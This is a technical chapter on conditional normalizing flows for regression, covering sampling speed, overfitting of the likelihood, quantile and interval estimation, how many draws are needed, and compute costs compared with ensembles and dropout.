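A modeller can train a continuous flow by maximum likelihood, solving the equation at every training step. Flow matching avoids this by turning training into ordinary regression. It draws a latent z and a time t, places h_t = (1 − t)z + ty on the straight line to an observed target, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(h_t,t,x)-(y-z)\big\|^2$$

This means training takes little computation, but drawing samples and computing likelihoods still require the solver. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solver usually needs 100 to 1,000 evaluations of the velocity. That range comes from image models, and a smooth velocity over a few targets would probably need fewer.

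| Layer type | Sequential evaluations to score, K layers | To draw, K layers | Score / draw with d = 50, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine coupling | K | K | 8 / 8 |
| Masked autoregressive | K | K × d | 8 / 400 |
| Inverse autoregressive | K × d | K | 400 / 8 |
| Spline | Same as the coupling or autoregressive layer it sits in | Same | Same |
| Continuous | Solver's evaluations, plus divergences | Solver's evaluations | Depends on the solver, not on d or K |

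With 50 targets, a masked autoregressive flow takes 400 sequential steps to produce one draw, and 400 larger steps to produce ten thousand.

Most of this problem disappears when there is only one target. There are no earlier coordinates, so every layer's parameters depend only on x. One network can output them all at once, and both directions then need only arithmetic. Coupling layers don't apply because there is nothing to split, and affine layers can only give a Gaussian, so a spline is the natural choice. A spline with eight intervals and fixed end slopes takes 23 numbers: eight widths, eight heights and seven inner slopes. A continuous flow still needs its solver steps, but the divergence reduces to a single derivative. With two or three targets, masked autoregressive layers are still quick to sample.

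### Speeding up the slow direction

Recent work on faster sampling mostly concerns images, where d is large. Much of it builds on TarFlow, an image model that makes its masked autoregressive layers out of transformers. A typical version has eight layers and cuts the image into 256 patches, so generating one image takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 sequential steps (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow*).

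Jacobi iteration replaces these steps by guessing every coordinate, then repeatedly recomputing all of them in parallel from the previous guess. For example, if three targets are given by y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ + 0.5y₁ and y₃ = z₃ + 0.5y₂, and every z is 1, the guesses go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), then (1, 1.5, 1.5), then (1, 1.5, 1.75), which is the exact answer. Each round makes at least one more coordinate exactly right, so d rounds always suffice. The method saves time when the guesses get close enough in far fewer than d rounds.

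In *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that most later layers of TarFlow needed only three to eight rounds of Jacobi iteration, compared with 255 or 1,023 steps for sequential sampling. The first layer, which works on pure noise, converged much more slowly, so they ran it sequentially and used Jacobi iteration for the rest. This made sampling 3.6 to 4.7 times faster on three image datasets. On the dataset with the largest images, using Jacobi iteration for every layer was slower than sequential sampling (219 seconds per batch against 186) because each round recomputes the whole sequence.

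They also tested small masked autoregressive flows, which are closer to what a regression model would use. These eight-layer flows use plain networks, which store no intermediate results that Jacobi iteration would lose, so it helped in every layer. Drawing 100,000 samples of a simulated magnet took 1.07 seconds instead of 16.84, and drawing 100 small images took 15 seconds instead of 281. The speedups depend on stopping the iteration early, which makes the samples slightly inexact. On one dataset, the standard score for image quality worsened from 9.71 to 10.20. A regression user could set a stricter stopping rule to get more accurate samples more slowly.

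The iteration can also produce large errors before it converges. Liu and Qin (2025), in *Accelerate TarFlow Sampling with GS-Jacobi Iteration*, sped up four TarFlow models by factors of 2.5 to 5.3, but they first had to split one or two slow layers in each model into segments and solve the segments in order, iterating within each. The starting guess also mattered. In one layer, starting from the previous layer's output gave an error of about 540,000 after the first round, while starting almost entirely from zeros gave an error of 10. *STARFlow-V* (2025), a paper on video generation, notes that convergence is fast when the map is sufficiently contractive, for instance because the modeller has capped its scales. However, capping the scales can leave more probability in the bridge between separate branches.

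Lu and colleagues replace the exact inverse with a second, unconstrained network trained to approximate it. This network produces an image in one evaluation, up to two orders of magnitude faster than their TarFlow baseline and with better image quality. In regression, however, the draws would come from a slightly different distribution than the one whose density the first network computes. Users would have to test the draws separately, because a good likelihood would no longer be evidence that the draws are good.

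For continuous flows, the goal is to take a few long steps instead of hundreds of short ones, but running the same solver with fewer steps makes the computed density wrong. For example, if v = −2h, one long step sends z to −z. This doesn't stretch or compress anything, so the log density should stay the same, but the formula adds 2 nats. Ai and colleagues measured the effect on small photographs. Their flow-matching model had a negative log-likelihood of 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps, but the same calculation with eight steps gave a meaningless value of −9.93.

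To fix this, they train the network to predict the result of a long step directly, with a second output for the change in log density. One version matched the reference value of 3.12 with eight steps and gave 2.87 with four. OuYang and colleagues improved the training of the second output by replacing the random divergence estimate with a target that doesn't require the divergence. On small molecules with 66 to 189 coordinates, their model produced draws and their densities in 4 to 16 evaluations. It was about ten times faster than a TarFlow-style normalizing flow and about a hundred times faster than another few-step method that computes full Jacobians.

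These few-step densities are learned approximations, and their average can be correct even when individual values are wrong. On 64-pixel photographs of faces, both few-step methods matched the reference average of 1.75 bits per dimension with four steps. The average error for a single image was 0.24 bits per dimension for the method of Ai and colleagues and 0.12 for that of OuYang and colleagues. Even the smaller error adds up to nearly 1,500 bits over an image's 12,288 dimensions. The total error could be much smaller in a regression problem with only a few targets, but none of these tests was on regression, so an exact layer is still the better choice for a user who needs the density of particular outcomes.

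### Connecting the flow to the backbone

A modeller can train the backbone and the flow head together, or attach a flow head to a finished backbone and freeze the backbone's weights. Freezing takes less compute, because the modeller can compute the backbone's features once and store them. It also leaves fewer weights to overfit and keeps any existing point prediction unchanged. However, a backbone trained on squared error may discard information that affects only the shape of the distribution, because that information doesn't help reduce squared error.

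In the two-branch data, for example, the mean of y is about 15 at both x = 0 and x ≈ 1.42, but the branches are 30 apart at x = 0 and 10 apart at x ≈ 1.42. A flow head that received only the predicted mean would have to give both inputs the same density. Taking features from an earlier layer of the backbone reduces this risk, and training the backbone and flow jointly removes its cause. With little data, it seems sensible to start with a frozen backbone and unfreeze it only if doing so improves the held-out likelihood.

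Flows for tabular data offer a partial test. Decision trees are often the strongest models for tables of modest size, but most probabilistic versions assume a simple family such as the Gaussian. TreeFlow uses a tree ensemble to extract features and passes them to a conditional flow, without training the two parts together. *NodeFlow* (2024) makes joint training possible by replacing hard splits with soft ones. At each level of a tree, a smooth function gives the probability of going left or right, based on a learned combination of the inputs and a learned threshold. A tree of depth m has 2^m leaves, and its output is

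$$\sum_{j=1}^{2^m} r_j\, l_j(x)$$

where l_j(x) is the probability of reaching leaf j and r_j is that leaf's learned response. The outputs of many such trees form the context for a continuous flow, and the gradient of the negative log-likelihood passes through both parts. On datasets with one target, NodeFlow and TreeFlow performed about equally well, each winning on some. Joint training therefore brought no clear gain there, although the comparison is not a clean one because the two models also use different trees.

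#### Choosing the context

The context is the information about x that the flow head receives. For an image it would be the backbone's features, and for a time series it could be a summary of recent observations. *Conditional Normalizing Flows for Forward and Backward Joint State and Parameter Estimation* compared ways of summarizing five noisy observations. One used a transformer, which relates all the observations to each other, and another used Mamba, which processes them in order and updates an internal state. The masked autoregressive flow was small, with ten layers and a context of four to six numbers.

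A third version kept the transformer but changed the loss. Writing h_k for the output of layer k, it minimised

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\|h_{k+1}-h_k\|} + \lambda_3\,\overline{(-\log p_Z(h_k))}$$

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and the bars are averages over layers and examples. The second term, called kinetic, penalises layers that move points a long way, and the third keeps intermediate outputs in likely regions of the base distribution. Together they discourage a long stack of layers from taking detours that cancel out.

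The tests used a vehicle that can turn in different directions at a fork, and an epidemic model that tracks susceptible, infected and recovered people. In both, the flow predicted the next state and an earlier one. The table averages the published results over these two kinds of prediction, and over positions for the vehicle and population groups for the epidemic.

| Test (lower is better) | Transformer | Transformer, kinetic loss | Mamba |
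|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, divergence from truth | 4.60 | 4.57 | 4.46 |
| Epidemic, one simulated course | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.14 |
| Epidemic, many simulated courses | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.52 |
| Real COVID-19 data, negative log-likelihood | −2.35 | −2.25 | −1.61 |

Mamba did best in all the simulations but worst on the real data from San Francisco, which the flows were tested on after training only on simulated epidemics. On that data, the transformer assigned the observed outcomes about twice the density that Mamba did. Most differences in the simulations are small enough that a new random seed might reverse them, and all three versions remained far from the truth on the vehicle data. The kinetic loss helped in two tests and hurt in two. The comparison gives little reason to prefer one encoder in general, and the reversal on real data suggests choosing between them by testing on data similar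 to what the model will be used on.

### Preparing the targets and the base

Flows train more easily when each target has roughly the same scale as the base distribution. The usual approach is to subtract the training mean and divide by the training standard deviation s. Because this changes the units of the density, the negative log-likelihood in the original units is higher by ln s for each target. If electricity demand has a standard deviation of 250 megawatts, the difference is 5.52 nats, which is larger than most improvements from one model to another. Likelihoods from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same units.

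#### Bounded and discrete targets

An ordinary flow gives some probability to every real number, including impossible ones. A logarithm solves this for positive targets, and for a target between 0 and 1 the flow can model v = ln(y/(1 − y)). The density of y is then

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p_V(v|x)}{y(1-y)}$$

and every draw falls inside the bounds after the inverse transformation. Neither transformation can handle values exactly on a bound. Daily rainfall, for example, is often exactly zero, so a model needs a separate output for the probability of no rain, with the flow describing the amount on wet days.

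Discrete targets cause a subtler failure. A flow can place an ever narrower spike on each whole number, and the density there, and with it the likelihood, rises without limit. The standard remedy adds fresh uniform noise u between 0 and 1 to each count during training. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_u \log p(y+u|x) \;\le\; \log \int_0^1 p(y+u|x)\,du$$

The right side is the log probability that the model assigns to the whole number y, so training on noisy counts raises a lower bound on a proper likelihood. Rounding the model's draws down turns them into counts. Measurements recorded to one or two decimals need the same treatment if values repeat often.

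#### Heavy tails

A standard Gaussian base suits targets whose extremes are rare. If the slope of the map from z to y never exceeds L, the tails of y can be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation L. Splines usually continue as straight lines beyond their last knots, so this limit applies to them too. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. To reproduce it exactly, a map must send z = 3.07 to y = 10 and z = 4.73 to y = 100. The average slope between those points is 54, and the slope keeps growing further out.

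Using a Student's t distribution as the base makes heavy-tailed targets easy to represent and reduces the influence of outliers on training. At z = 10, the part of the loss that grows with distance from the centre is 50 nats under a standard Gaussian base and 7.1 under a t base with three degrees of freedom. If the targets have light tails, however, the flow has to learn to compress the tails of the base, and it will occasionally produce absurd samples if it fails to do so.

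### Overfitting the likelihood

Likelihood training rewards high density at the observed targets, and a flexible model trained on few examples can achieve this by memorising them. Memorising is easy in regression because each input is usually unique, so the network can learn which target goes with which input. The predicted density for each training input then becomes a narrow spike at its target.

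Even the simplest conditional flow, with one affine layer, can overfit badly. Suppose the true noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so that a correct model has an expected loss of 1.42 nats. If the network instead fits every training target exactly and predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, its training loss falls to −1.38. On new cases, the predicted mean is off by the noise in the new target plus the noise memorised from nearby training targets. If each contributes a variance of 1, the expected held-out loss is −1.38 + 2/(2 × 0.01) = 98.6 nats. Reducing the predicted standard deviation to 0.01 would lower the training loss by another 2.3 nats but raise the held-out loss to about 10,000.

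When a flow overfits, its training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss levels off and then rises, sometimes steeply. The mean held-out loss can be misleading on its own, because a single target in a region of almost no predicted density can dominate it. Plotting the median beside the mean helps distinguish a few very poor predictions from a general decline. It also helps to plot some of the predicted densities, since peaks much narrower than the known measurement error are almost certainly due to memorisation.

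The easiest way to limit overfitting is to stop training when the held-out loss is lowest. NodeFlow sets aside a fifth of the training data to choose the number of training passes. A smaller flow also helps. For the vehicle problem, the 2026 comparison of encoders used a ten-layer flow on its main dataset of about 1.5 million data points, but four layers and half as many training iterations on a sparse dataset of about 1,500. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout in the backbone also make the training data harder to memorise.

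Adding fresh noise to the targets on every pass limits how much a spike in the density can lower the training loss. In the affine example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, even a model that has memorised the training data cannot get an average training loss below −0.88. The noise also blurs the distribution slightly, raising the true variance from 1 to 1.01. But noise this small doesn't prevent memorising, and the held-out loss could still be very bad, so it works best together with early stopping. Liu and Qin tested TarFlow models trained with noise of 0.05 to 0.15 on pixels ranging from −1 to 1. Removing that noise from the finished images nearly doubles the computation needed to generate them, according to Lu and colleagues, but a regression model can usually leave the noise in.

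Limiting the scales is a weaker safeguard. Lu and colleagues clip each layer's parameters to a fixed range to keep intermediate values stable. Even if every log-scale lies between −1 and 1, eight layers can shrink a distribution by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Averaging several separately trained flows also dilutes spikes that only one of them has.

Some error will remain after all of this. In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) fitted a Gaussian to samples from a Gaussian, so the model family was exactly right and had only two parameters to estimate. A standard statistical test still rejected the fitted model once the test set was larger than the training set, whether training used 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. So rejection on a large enough test set does not prove overfitting. The gap between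 the held-out loss and its minimum is a better guide. With 1,000 training samples, this Gaussian's expected gap is only about 0.001 nats, which would not matter for most uses.

#### Training on quantiles

A different loss removes the reward for spikes. Autoregressive quantile flows learn the quantile function q(τ, x), the value that y falls below with probability τ. This is a flow with a uniform base, since putting a random τ between 0 and 1 into q gives a draw of y. Training minimises the quantile loss, averaged over τ:

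$$\rho_\tau(y-q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & y<q\end{cases}$$

For τ = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large when q is one unit below the target as when it is one unit above, so the best q is the value that 90% of targets fall below. Twice the average loss over all τ is the continuous ranked probability score, which has the units of y and reduces to the absolute error when the prediction is a single number. With several targets, q for each one also depends on the targets before it, and the losses are summed. Training requires no determinant, but sampling still draws the targets one at a time, as in a masked autoregressive layer.

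In the memorising example, the expected score on held-out data is 0.56 for the correct model and 1.07 for the memorised one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Overfitting roughly doubles this score but raises the negative log-likelihood from 1.42 to 98.6. The milder penalty makes training more stable on small or noisy datasets, but it also weakens the training signal for predicting rare outcomes correctly. A prediction that gives an event almost no probability is penalised only slightly if the event happens close to the predicted range. Since the score depends on units, targets with different scales need standardising first, or those with the largest scale will dominate the training.

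## Reading off intervals and probabilities, and how many draws they need

A trained flow can compute the density of an outcome and produce draws, but users usually want quantities such as an interval or the chance of crossing a threshold. With one target, the flow's map gives almost all of these without random draws, but with several targets, most of them need draws, which add sampling error. More draws reduce this error but do not correct errors in the predicted density.

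### One target

Because an increasing map sends each quantile of the base distribution to the same quantile of y, quantiles and threshold probabilities follow directly:

$$q_\tau(x) = t\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau);x\big), \qquad P(y>c\,|\,x) = 1-\Phi\big(f(c;x)\big)$$

The median is t(0; x), and the central 90% interval goes from t(−1.645; x) to t(1.645; x). For the kinked map used earlier (y = z for negative z and 3z otherwise), that interval is −1.645 to 4.93. Each quantile takes one run of the flow head, and each threshold probability takes one run of its inverse. The density of a given outcome also takes one inverse run, however many targets the model predicts.

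The mean takes a little more work, but averaging t over evenly spaced quantiles of the base, such as its 5%, 15%, …, 95% points, approximates it well. For the kinked map, these ten evaluations give 0.77, close to the exact 0.80. The average of ten random draws would have a standard error of 0.66, and matching the accuracy of the quantile average would take about 7,000 draws.

A highest-density region is the smallest region with a given probability. You can find a 90% region for a single target by computing the density on a fine grid of y values and adding cells, densest first, until their probabilities total 90%. For the kinked map, this region runs from −2.04 to 4.22, which is 5% shorter than the interval between quantiles. In the two-branch example, the region was about a third as long as the interval between quantiles because it left out the gap.

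| Quantity | One target | Several targets |
|---|---|---|
| Density of a given outcome | One inverse run | One inverse run |
| Median or quantile of a target | Base quantile through the map | Draws |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | One inverse run | Draws |
| Mean | Grid of base quantiles | Draws |
| Region of known probability | Interval between quantiles | Image of a ball in the latent space |
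| Highest-density region | Density on a grid | Draws, ranked by density |
| Entropy | Grid of base quantiles | Draws |

### Several targets

With several targets, each one usually depends on the whole latent vector, so its quantiles no longer match those of a single latent coordinate. But a latent region and its image under the invertible map still have the same probability. If the base is a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the squared distance from the centre follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. When d = 2, a ball with a squared radius of 5.99 contains 95% of the probability, so its image contains 95% of the predicted outcomes. When d = 10, the squared radius is 18.3.

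*Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues, 2026) uses such regions to schedule power systems. The method finds the largest latent ball whose image contains only outcomes the system can handle. If the flow is accurate, the ball's probability is a lower bound on the probability of safe operation. On test data shaped like two crescents, one for each of two conditions, the squared radii r² were 3.12 and 2.84. With two targets, the ball's probability is 1 − exp(−r²/2), which gives 79% and 76%. The shares of fresh samples that fell inside were 79% and 75%. That flow was trained on 100,000 examples. With 1,000, the calculated probability was up to five percentage points too low.

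Fang and colleagues warn that the true coverage of such a region can be far from its nominal value where the flow fits badly, especially for inputs unlike the training data. They also note that mapping only the ball's surface is enough to draw the region's outline, and that the region's volume is the ball's volume times the average of |det J_t| over points spread uniformly in the ball. For the linear map with determinant 6 used earlier, the 95% region has an area of π × 5.99 × 6 ≈ 113, and computing it needs no sampling because the determinant is constant.

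The image of a ball under the flow is always connected, which Fang and colleagues count as an advantage because the region is easier to interpret. That seems right for their map of New York taxi drop-offs, where competing methods produced scattered small discs. But if the outcomes form separate branches, a connected region must include some of the empty space between them. The region is also not, in general, a highest-density region, because the flow stretches some parts of the ball more than others.

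A user can find the highest-density region from draws in any number of dimensions. For a 90% region, the user takes 1,000 draws, computes the density of each, and finds the value that 90% of these densities exceed. An outcome belongs to the region if its density is above that value. Under the flow, the region's probability is 90%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. This procedure tests whether a given outcome is in the region, which is often all the user needs, but it doesn't produce an outline of the region.

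The probability of an arbitrary region, such as a box with limits on every target, has no closed form even for most correlated Gaussians. The simplest estimate is the share of draws that fall inside the region. *Efficient CDF Approximations for Normalizing Flows* (Sastry, Lehrmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs only points on the region's boundary. The method converts the probability into a volume under a uniform base, then computes that volume from the flux of a vector field through the boundary.

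With 4,000 points and two targets, their method had an average relative error of 0.15%, against 3.1% for counting draws. With five targets, their method was no longer more accurate, with an error of 7.8% against 7.3%. The number of targets doesn't directly affect the error from counting draws. The absolute error from counting draws fell by half, so its relative error probably grew because the regions tested in five dimensions contained less probability.

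Some quantities combine several targets, such as total demand across regions or the drag on a car computed from a pressure field. The simplest approach is to apply the calculation to each complete draw and summarise the results. Combining the targets' separate standard deviations would ignore their correlations, as Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out for engineering models in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*.

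### Sampling error

For S independent draws from a predictive distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard errors are:

$$\text{mean: } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt S} \qquad \text{probability } p\text{: } \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}} \qquad \tau\text{-quantile: } \frac{1}{p(q_\tau|x)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{S}}$$

The quantile formula follows from the probability formula. The share of draws below the true quantile varies around τ with standard error √(τ(1−τ)/S). Dividing this error by the density at the quantile converts it into units of y, because the same change in share corresponds to a smaller change in y where the density is higher. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) proves a version for correlated draws, whose extra terms vanish here because a flow's draws are independent.

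For a standard deviation estimated from Gaussian draws, the relative error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(S-1)}}$$

because the sample variance has a relative error of √(2/(S−1)) and taking the square root halves it. Heavy tails make this worse. With draws from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the relative error is about twice as large.

The table applies these formulas to a standard normal prediction.

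| Draws | Error of mean | Relative error of standard deviation | Error of 95% quantile | Error of a 5% probability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 35% | formula unreliable | 9.7 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 16% | 0.47 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 7% | 0.21 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 5% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Every error is proportional to 1/√S, so one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many draws. The quantile's error is a fixed multiple of the mean's error. *Sampling errors of quantile estimations from finite samples of data* (Roy, Laprise and Gachon, 2016) also presents it this way for two distributions common in climate science. For a Gaussian, the multiple is 1.25 at the median, 2.11 at the 95% quantile and 3.73 at the 99% quantile.

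The quantile formula fails where the density is almost zero. In the two-branch example at x = 1, the true median is 16.4, in the middle of the gap. The median of 1,001 draws would usually land near 10 or near 22, depending on which branch received more draws. A user who sees a sampled quantile jump like this should look at the density before taking more draws.

A user who checks many thresholds at once can use a bound that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), on very large weather ensembles, derives its quantile errors from such a bound. With S draws, the largest gap between the sampled and exact cumulative probabilities, over all values of y, averages at most √(π/(2S)), which is 12.5 percentage points for 100 draws and 1.25 for 10,000.

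Measured coverage can stabilize with far fewer draws than the individual intervals need. *PODiff* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to sharpen coarse maps of sea-surface temperature, reports slightly better coverage with 100 draws than with 50, and almost no further change with 200. Coverage is averaged over many locations and days, so errors in the individual intervals partly cancel. With 100 Gaussian draws, each end of a 90% interval is still off by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

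### Five members or twenty passes

Five ensemble members and 20 dropout passes are small samples if each returns only a single number. If the outputs follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, 90% of the standard deviations estimated from five outputs will fall between 0.42 and 1.54, and 90% of those estimated from 20 outputs will fall between 0.73 and 1.26. With a five-member ensemble, the estimates for two inputs with the same true standard deviation can easily differ by a factor of two.

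Quantile estimates are worse, because five draws contain almost no information about the tails. A new draw from the same distribution falls between the lowest and highest of five draws only 67% of the time, and between the lowest and highest of 20 only 90% of the time. For a standard normal, the usual interpolation rule puts the 95% quantile of five draws just below the largest draw, at 1.03 on average, when the true value is 1.645. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (Fahad and Singh, 2026) aims to improve a weather ensemble with four members, so the ensemble's 10% and 90% quantiles are close to its lowest and highest values.

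Using few draws also distorts scores. The usual estimate of the continuous ranked probability score from S draws is too high, by an average factor of 1 + 1/S for a perfectly calibrated forecast. That adds 25% with four draws and 1% with 90. Fahad and Singh's flow-matching model beat the four-member ensemble on precipitation by 32% when it used 90 draws, but by 22% when both used four. Comparisons of a flow with a small ensemble should therefore use equal numbers of draws or a score computed without draws.

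Most of these problems go away if each member outputs a Gaussian. The cumulative probability of the pooled mixture is then the average of the members' cumulative probabilities, as Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, writes it for models with uncertain weights:

$$F(y|x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu_m(x)}{\sigma_m(x)}\right)$$

The τ-quantile is the y at which F equals τ, and bisection can find it. Halving the search range 20 times narrows it by a factor of about a million, without running the networks again.

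Suppose five members predict means of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 2. The mixture of their predictions has a 95% quantile of 14.03 and a 5.1% probability of exceeding 14. Treating the five means as draws would give a 95% quantile of 11.8 and a probability of zero, mostly because it leaves out the spread that each member predicts. Tangsali and colleagues report the same limitation in their own ensembles and dropout models, whose point outputs capture only disagreement between models. They rescale the intervals on held-out data before using them.

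The same method works for an ensemble of one-target flows, with Φ(f_m(y; x)) in place of each term, but each search step requires running every flow head in the inverse direction.

Computing the mixture exactly removes the sampling error for these five members, but a different five would still give a different mixture. In the example, the members' own variance is 4 and the disagreement term is 2, for a total standard deviation of 2.45. If the disagreement's standard deviation is off by 35% in either direction, the total becomes about 2.2 or 2.8. The error in the total is modest when aleatoric uncertainty dominates, but it rises to nearly 35% far from the training data, where disagreement makes up most of the total.

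Dividing by M also underestimates, on average, the disagreement variance across all the networks that the same training could produce, by 20% with five members and 5% with 20. Dividing by M − 1 corrects this. A dropout user can reduce the noise by running more passes, but an ensemble user has to train more networks.

Sampling is still useful for quantities that involve several inputs, such as total demand over the next 24 hours. Gopal notes that each simulated dataset should come from a single randomly chosen ensemble member, or a single dropout mask applied to every row. Suppose each hour's demand has independent noise with variance 1, and uncertainty about the weights adds an error, also with variance 1, that is the same for all 24 hours. The total then has a standard deviation of 24.5. Choosing a new member for each hour would treat the shared error as independent and give 6.9, even though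 each hour's variance would still be correct.

### Tails and entropies

For a rare event with probability p, relative error is usually the useful measure, and it equals √((1−p)/(pS)). The precision depends on the number of draws that land in the event, which is only about pS. Estimating a 5% probability with a relative error of 10% takes 1,900 draws, and estimating a 0.1% probability with the same relative error takes about 100,000. Extreme quantiles also need many draws because the density there is low. The 99.9% quantile of a Gaussian needs about 20 times as many draws as the 95% quantile for the same error in y.

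Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed to estimate a rare event's probability by sampling the rare region more often and weighting each draw to compensate. *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation* (Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese, 2023) trains a flow to produce mostly rare outcomes. One test estimated the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. Ordinary sampling needs 7.4 million draws for a 1% relative error, while the flow needed 376. But training the flow took 30,000 steps of 1,000 draws each, or 30 million draws, so the method saves computation only if the trained sampler is used repeatedly or the event is much rarer.

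A trained regression flow offers a simpler option. Draw z from a Gaussian centred on some point a in the rare region's latent image, and give each draw the weight

$$\frac{p_Z(z)}{p_Z(z-a)} = \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|^2 - a\cdot z\right)$$

The Jacobian cancels, and there is nothing to train. In the example above, centring the draws on 3 reduces the number needed from 7.4 million to about 34,000. With one target the exact formula makes this unnecessary, but with several targets it can save many draws. If the rare region has a second part far from a, the draws may never reach it, and the estimate will be too low while its apparent error stays small.

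More draws cannot correct a badly learned tail, and training data usually contain few extreme outcomes to learn it from. Fahad and Singh found that their 90-draw forecasts were still too narrow, and they don't regard the model's rare-event probabilities as calibrated.

The entropy of a flow's prediction, a measure of its overall spread, is

$$H(y|x) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log|\det J_t(z;x)|\big]$$

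The first term is the entropy of the base, which is known exactly, so only the log-determinant needs averaging. For the kinked map, the entropy is 1.419 + ½ ln 3 = 1.968 nats. Averaging −log p(y|x) over the draws also works, but it samples the base term, whose standard deviation is √(d/2), or 10 nats for 200 targets. Using the exact value usually gives a less noisy estimate, but not always, because variation in the base term and in the log-determinant can cancel. It therefore makes sense to compute both estimates and keep the one that varies less.

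Estimating entropy in high dimensions takes many draws because the log-determinant sums contributions from every target. Suppose there are 100 targets and each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 nats takes 2,500 draws if the contributions vary independently, but 250,000 if they rise and fall together. An ensemble of flows needs more computation per draw, because one has to compute each draw's density under every member, though some estimates of model disagreement need no draws.

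### Choosing the number of draws

1. Check whether the quantity needs draws at all. With one target, or with members that output Gaussians, it often doesn't.
2. Decide on the largest sampling error that would be acceptable, and set the standard error ε to half of it. The estimate will then be within the limit about 95% of the time.
3. Take 100 to 200 pilot draws to estimate the unknowns in the error formula, then solve for S. For a mean, S = (σ/ε)². For a probability, S = p(1−p)/ε². For a standard deviation with relative error r, S = 1 + 1/(2r²). If a rare event never occurs in the pilot, use the smallest probability that would matter to the decision as p.
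4. Take the S draws and check the error. For a quantile, whose formula contains an unknown density, resample the draws with replacement many times, recompute the quantile each time, and use the standard deviation of the results.
5. Stop when the sampling error is about a third of the model's own error. At that point, removing it completely would reduce the combined error by only about 5%.

For example, suppose a grid operator wants the 95% quantile of total demand across several regions to within 10 megawatts, and the pilot draws look roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. Then ε is 5, and S = (2.11 × 100/5)², or about 1,800 draws.

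The tolerance affects the required number of draws far more than the details of the formula do. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) used a pilot of 100 simulations per condition to plan a comparison of prediction methods, and found a worst-case variance of 0.2. At that variance, its target standard error of 0.0001 in an average score required 20 million scored predictions. A standard error of 0.001 would have required 200,000.

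Retraining the flow with a new random seed gives a rough idea of the model's own error. When Wedemeyer and colleagues did this, the coverage of the largest safe region for one of their two conditions fell from 79% to 51%. An estimate of either figure from 1,000 draws would have a standard error of less than two percentage points, so for that model a few more training runs would be more informative than another million draws.

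## Sampling cost compared with ensembles and dropout

A flow runs its backbone once per input, however many draws the user takes, because only the flow head has to run again for each draw. A deep ensemble runs one backbone for every member, and Monte Carlo dropout runs the same backbone again for every pass. Let B be the computation for one backbone pass and h the computation for one draw from the flow head. With S draws, K ensemble members and T dropout passes, predicting for one input costs

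$$\text{flow: } B + S\,h \qquad\quad \text{ensemble: } K\,B \qquad\quad \text{dropout: } T\,B$$

This leaves out the output layers of the ensemble and dropout networks, which are usually small. The flow takes less computation than the ensemble as long as

$$S < \frac{(K-1)\,B}{h}$$

and less than dropout as long as S is below (T − 1)B/h. If a backbone pass takes as much computation as 1,000 draws, the flow can produce 4,000 draws before it costs as much as a five-member ensemble. If a backbone pass takes only as much as ten draws, the limit is 40.

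Computation per prediction is only part of the cost:

| | Flow | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | K | 1 |
| Stored weights | One backbone and a flow head | K networks | One network |
| Computation per input | B + S·h | K·B | T·B |
| Shortest delay with unlimited parallel hardware | One backbone pass, then one draw | One backbone pass | One backbone pass |

Ensembles and dropout do better in the last row. Ensemble members run independently, so five graphics processors (GPUs) can run five members at once, and a single GPU can process several dropout passes as one batch. A flow has to finish its backbone pass before the flow head can start. An ensemble can therefore return a prediction sooner than a flow, even though it does several times as much computation. Delay matters most when a system handles one input at a time, as a robot does. When a server has a long queue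 of inputs, its hardware is already busy, so total computation determines how many it can process per second.

### Passes are not draws

When each ensemble member or dropout pass outputs a Gaussian, the pooled prediction is a mixture of Gaussians. Sampling from it means picking a member or pass at random and drawing from its Gaussian, without running any network again. The number of members or passes is therefore not a sample size, and five members or 20 passes are not directly comparable to 200 draws from a flow. With 78 targets and a full covariance matrix, a draw from the mixture takes about 6,000 arithmetic operations, compared with about three million for a draw from the flow in the radar study below. Once its five members have run, an ensemble can supply a million draws with very little extra computation.

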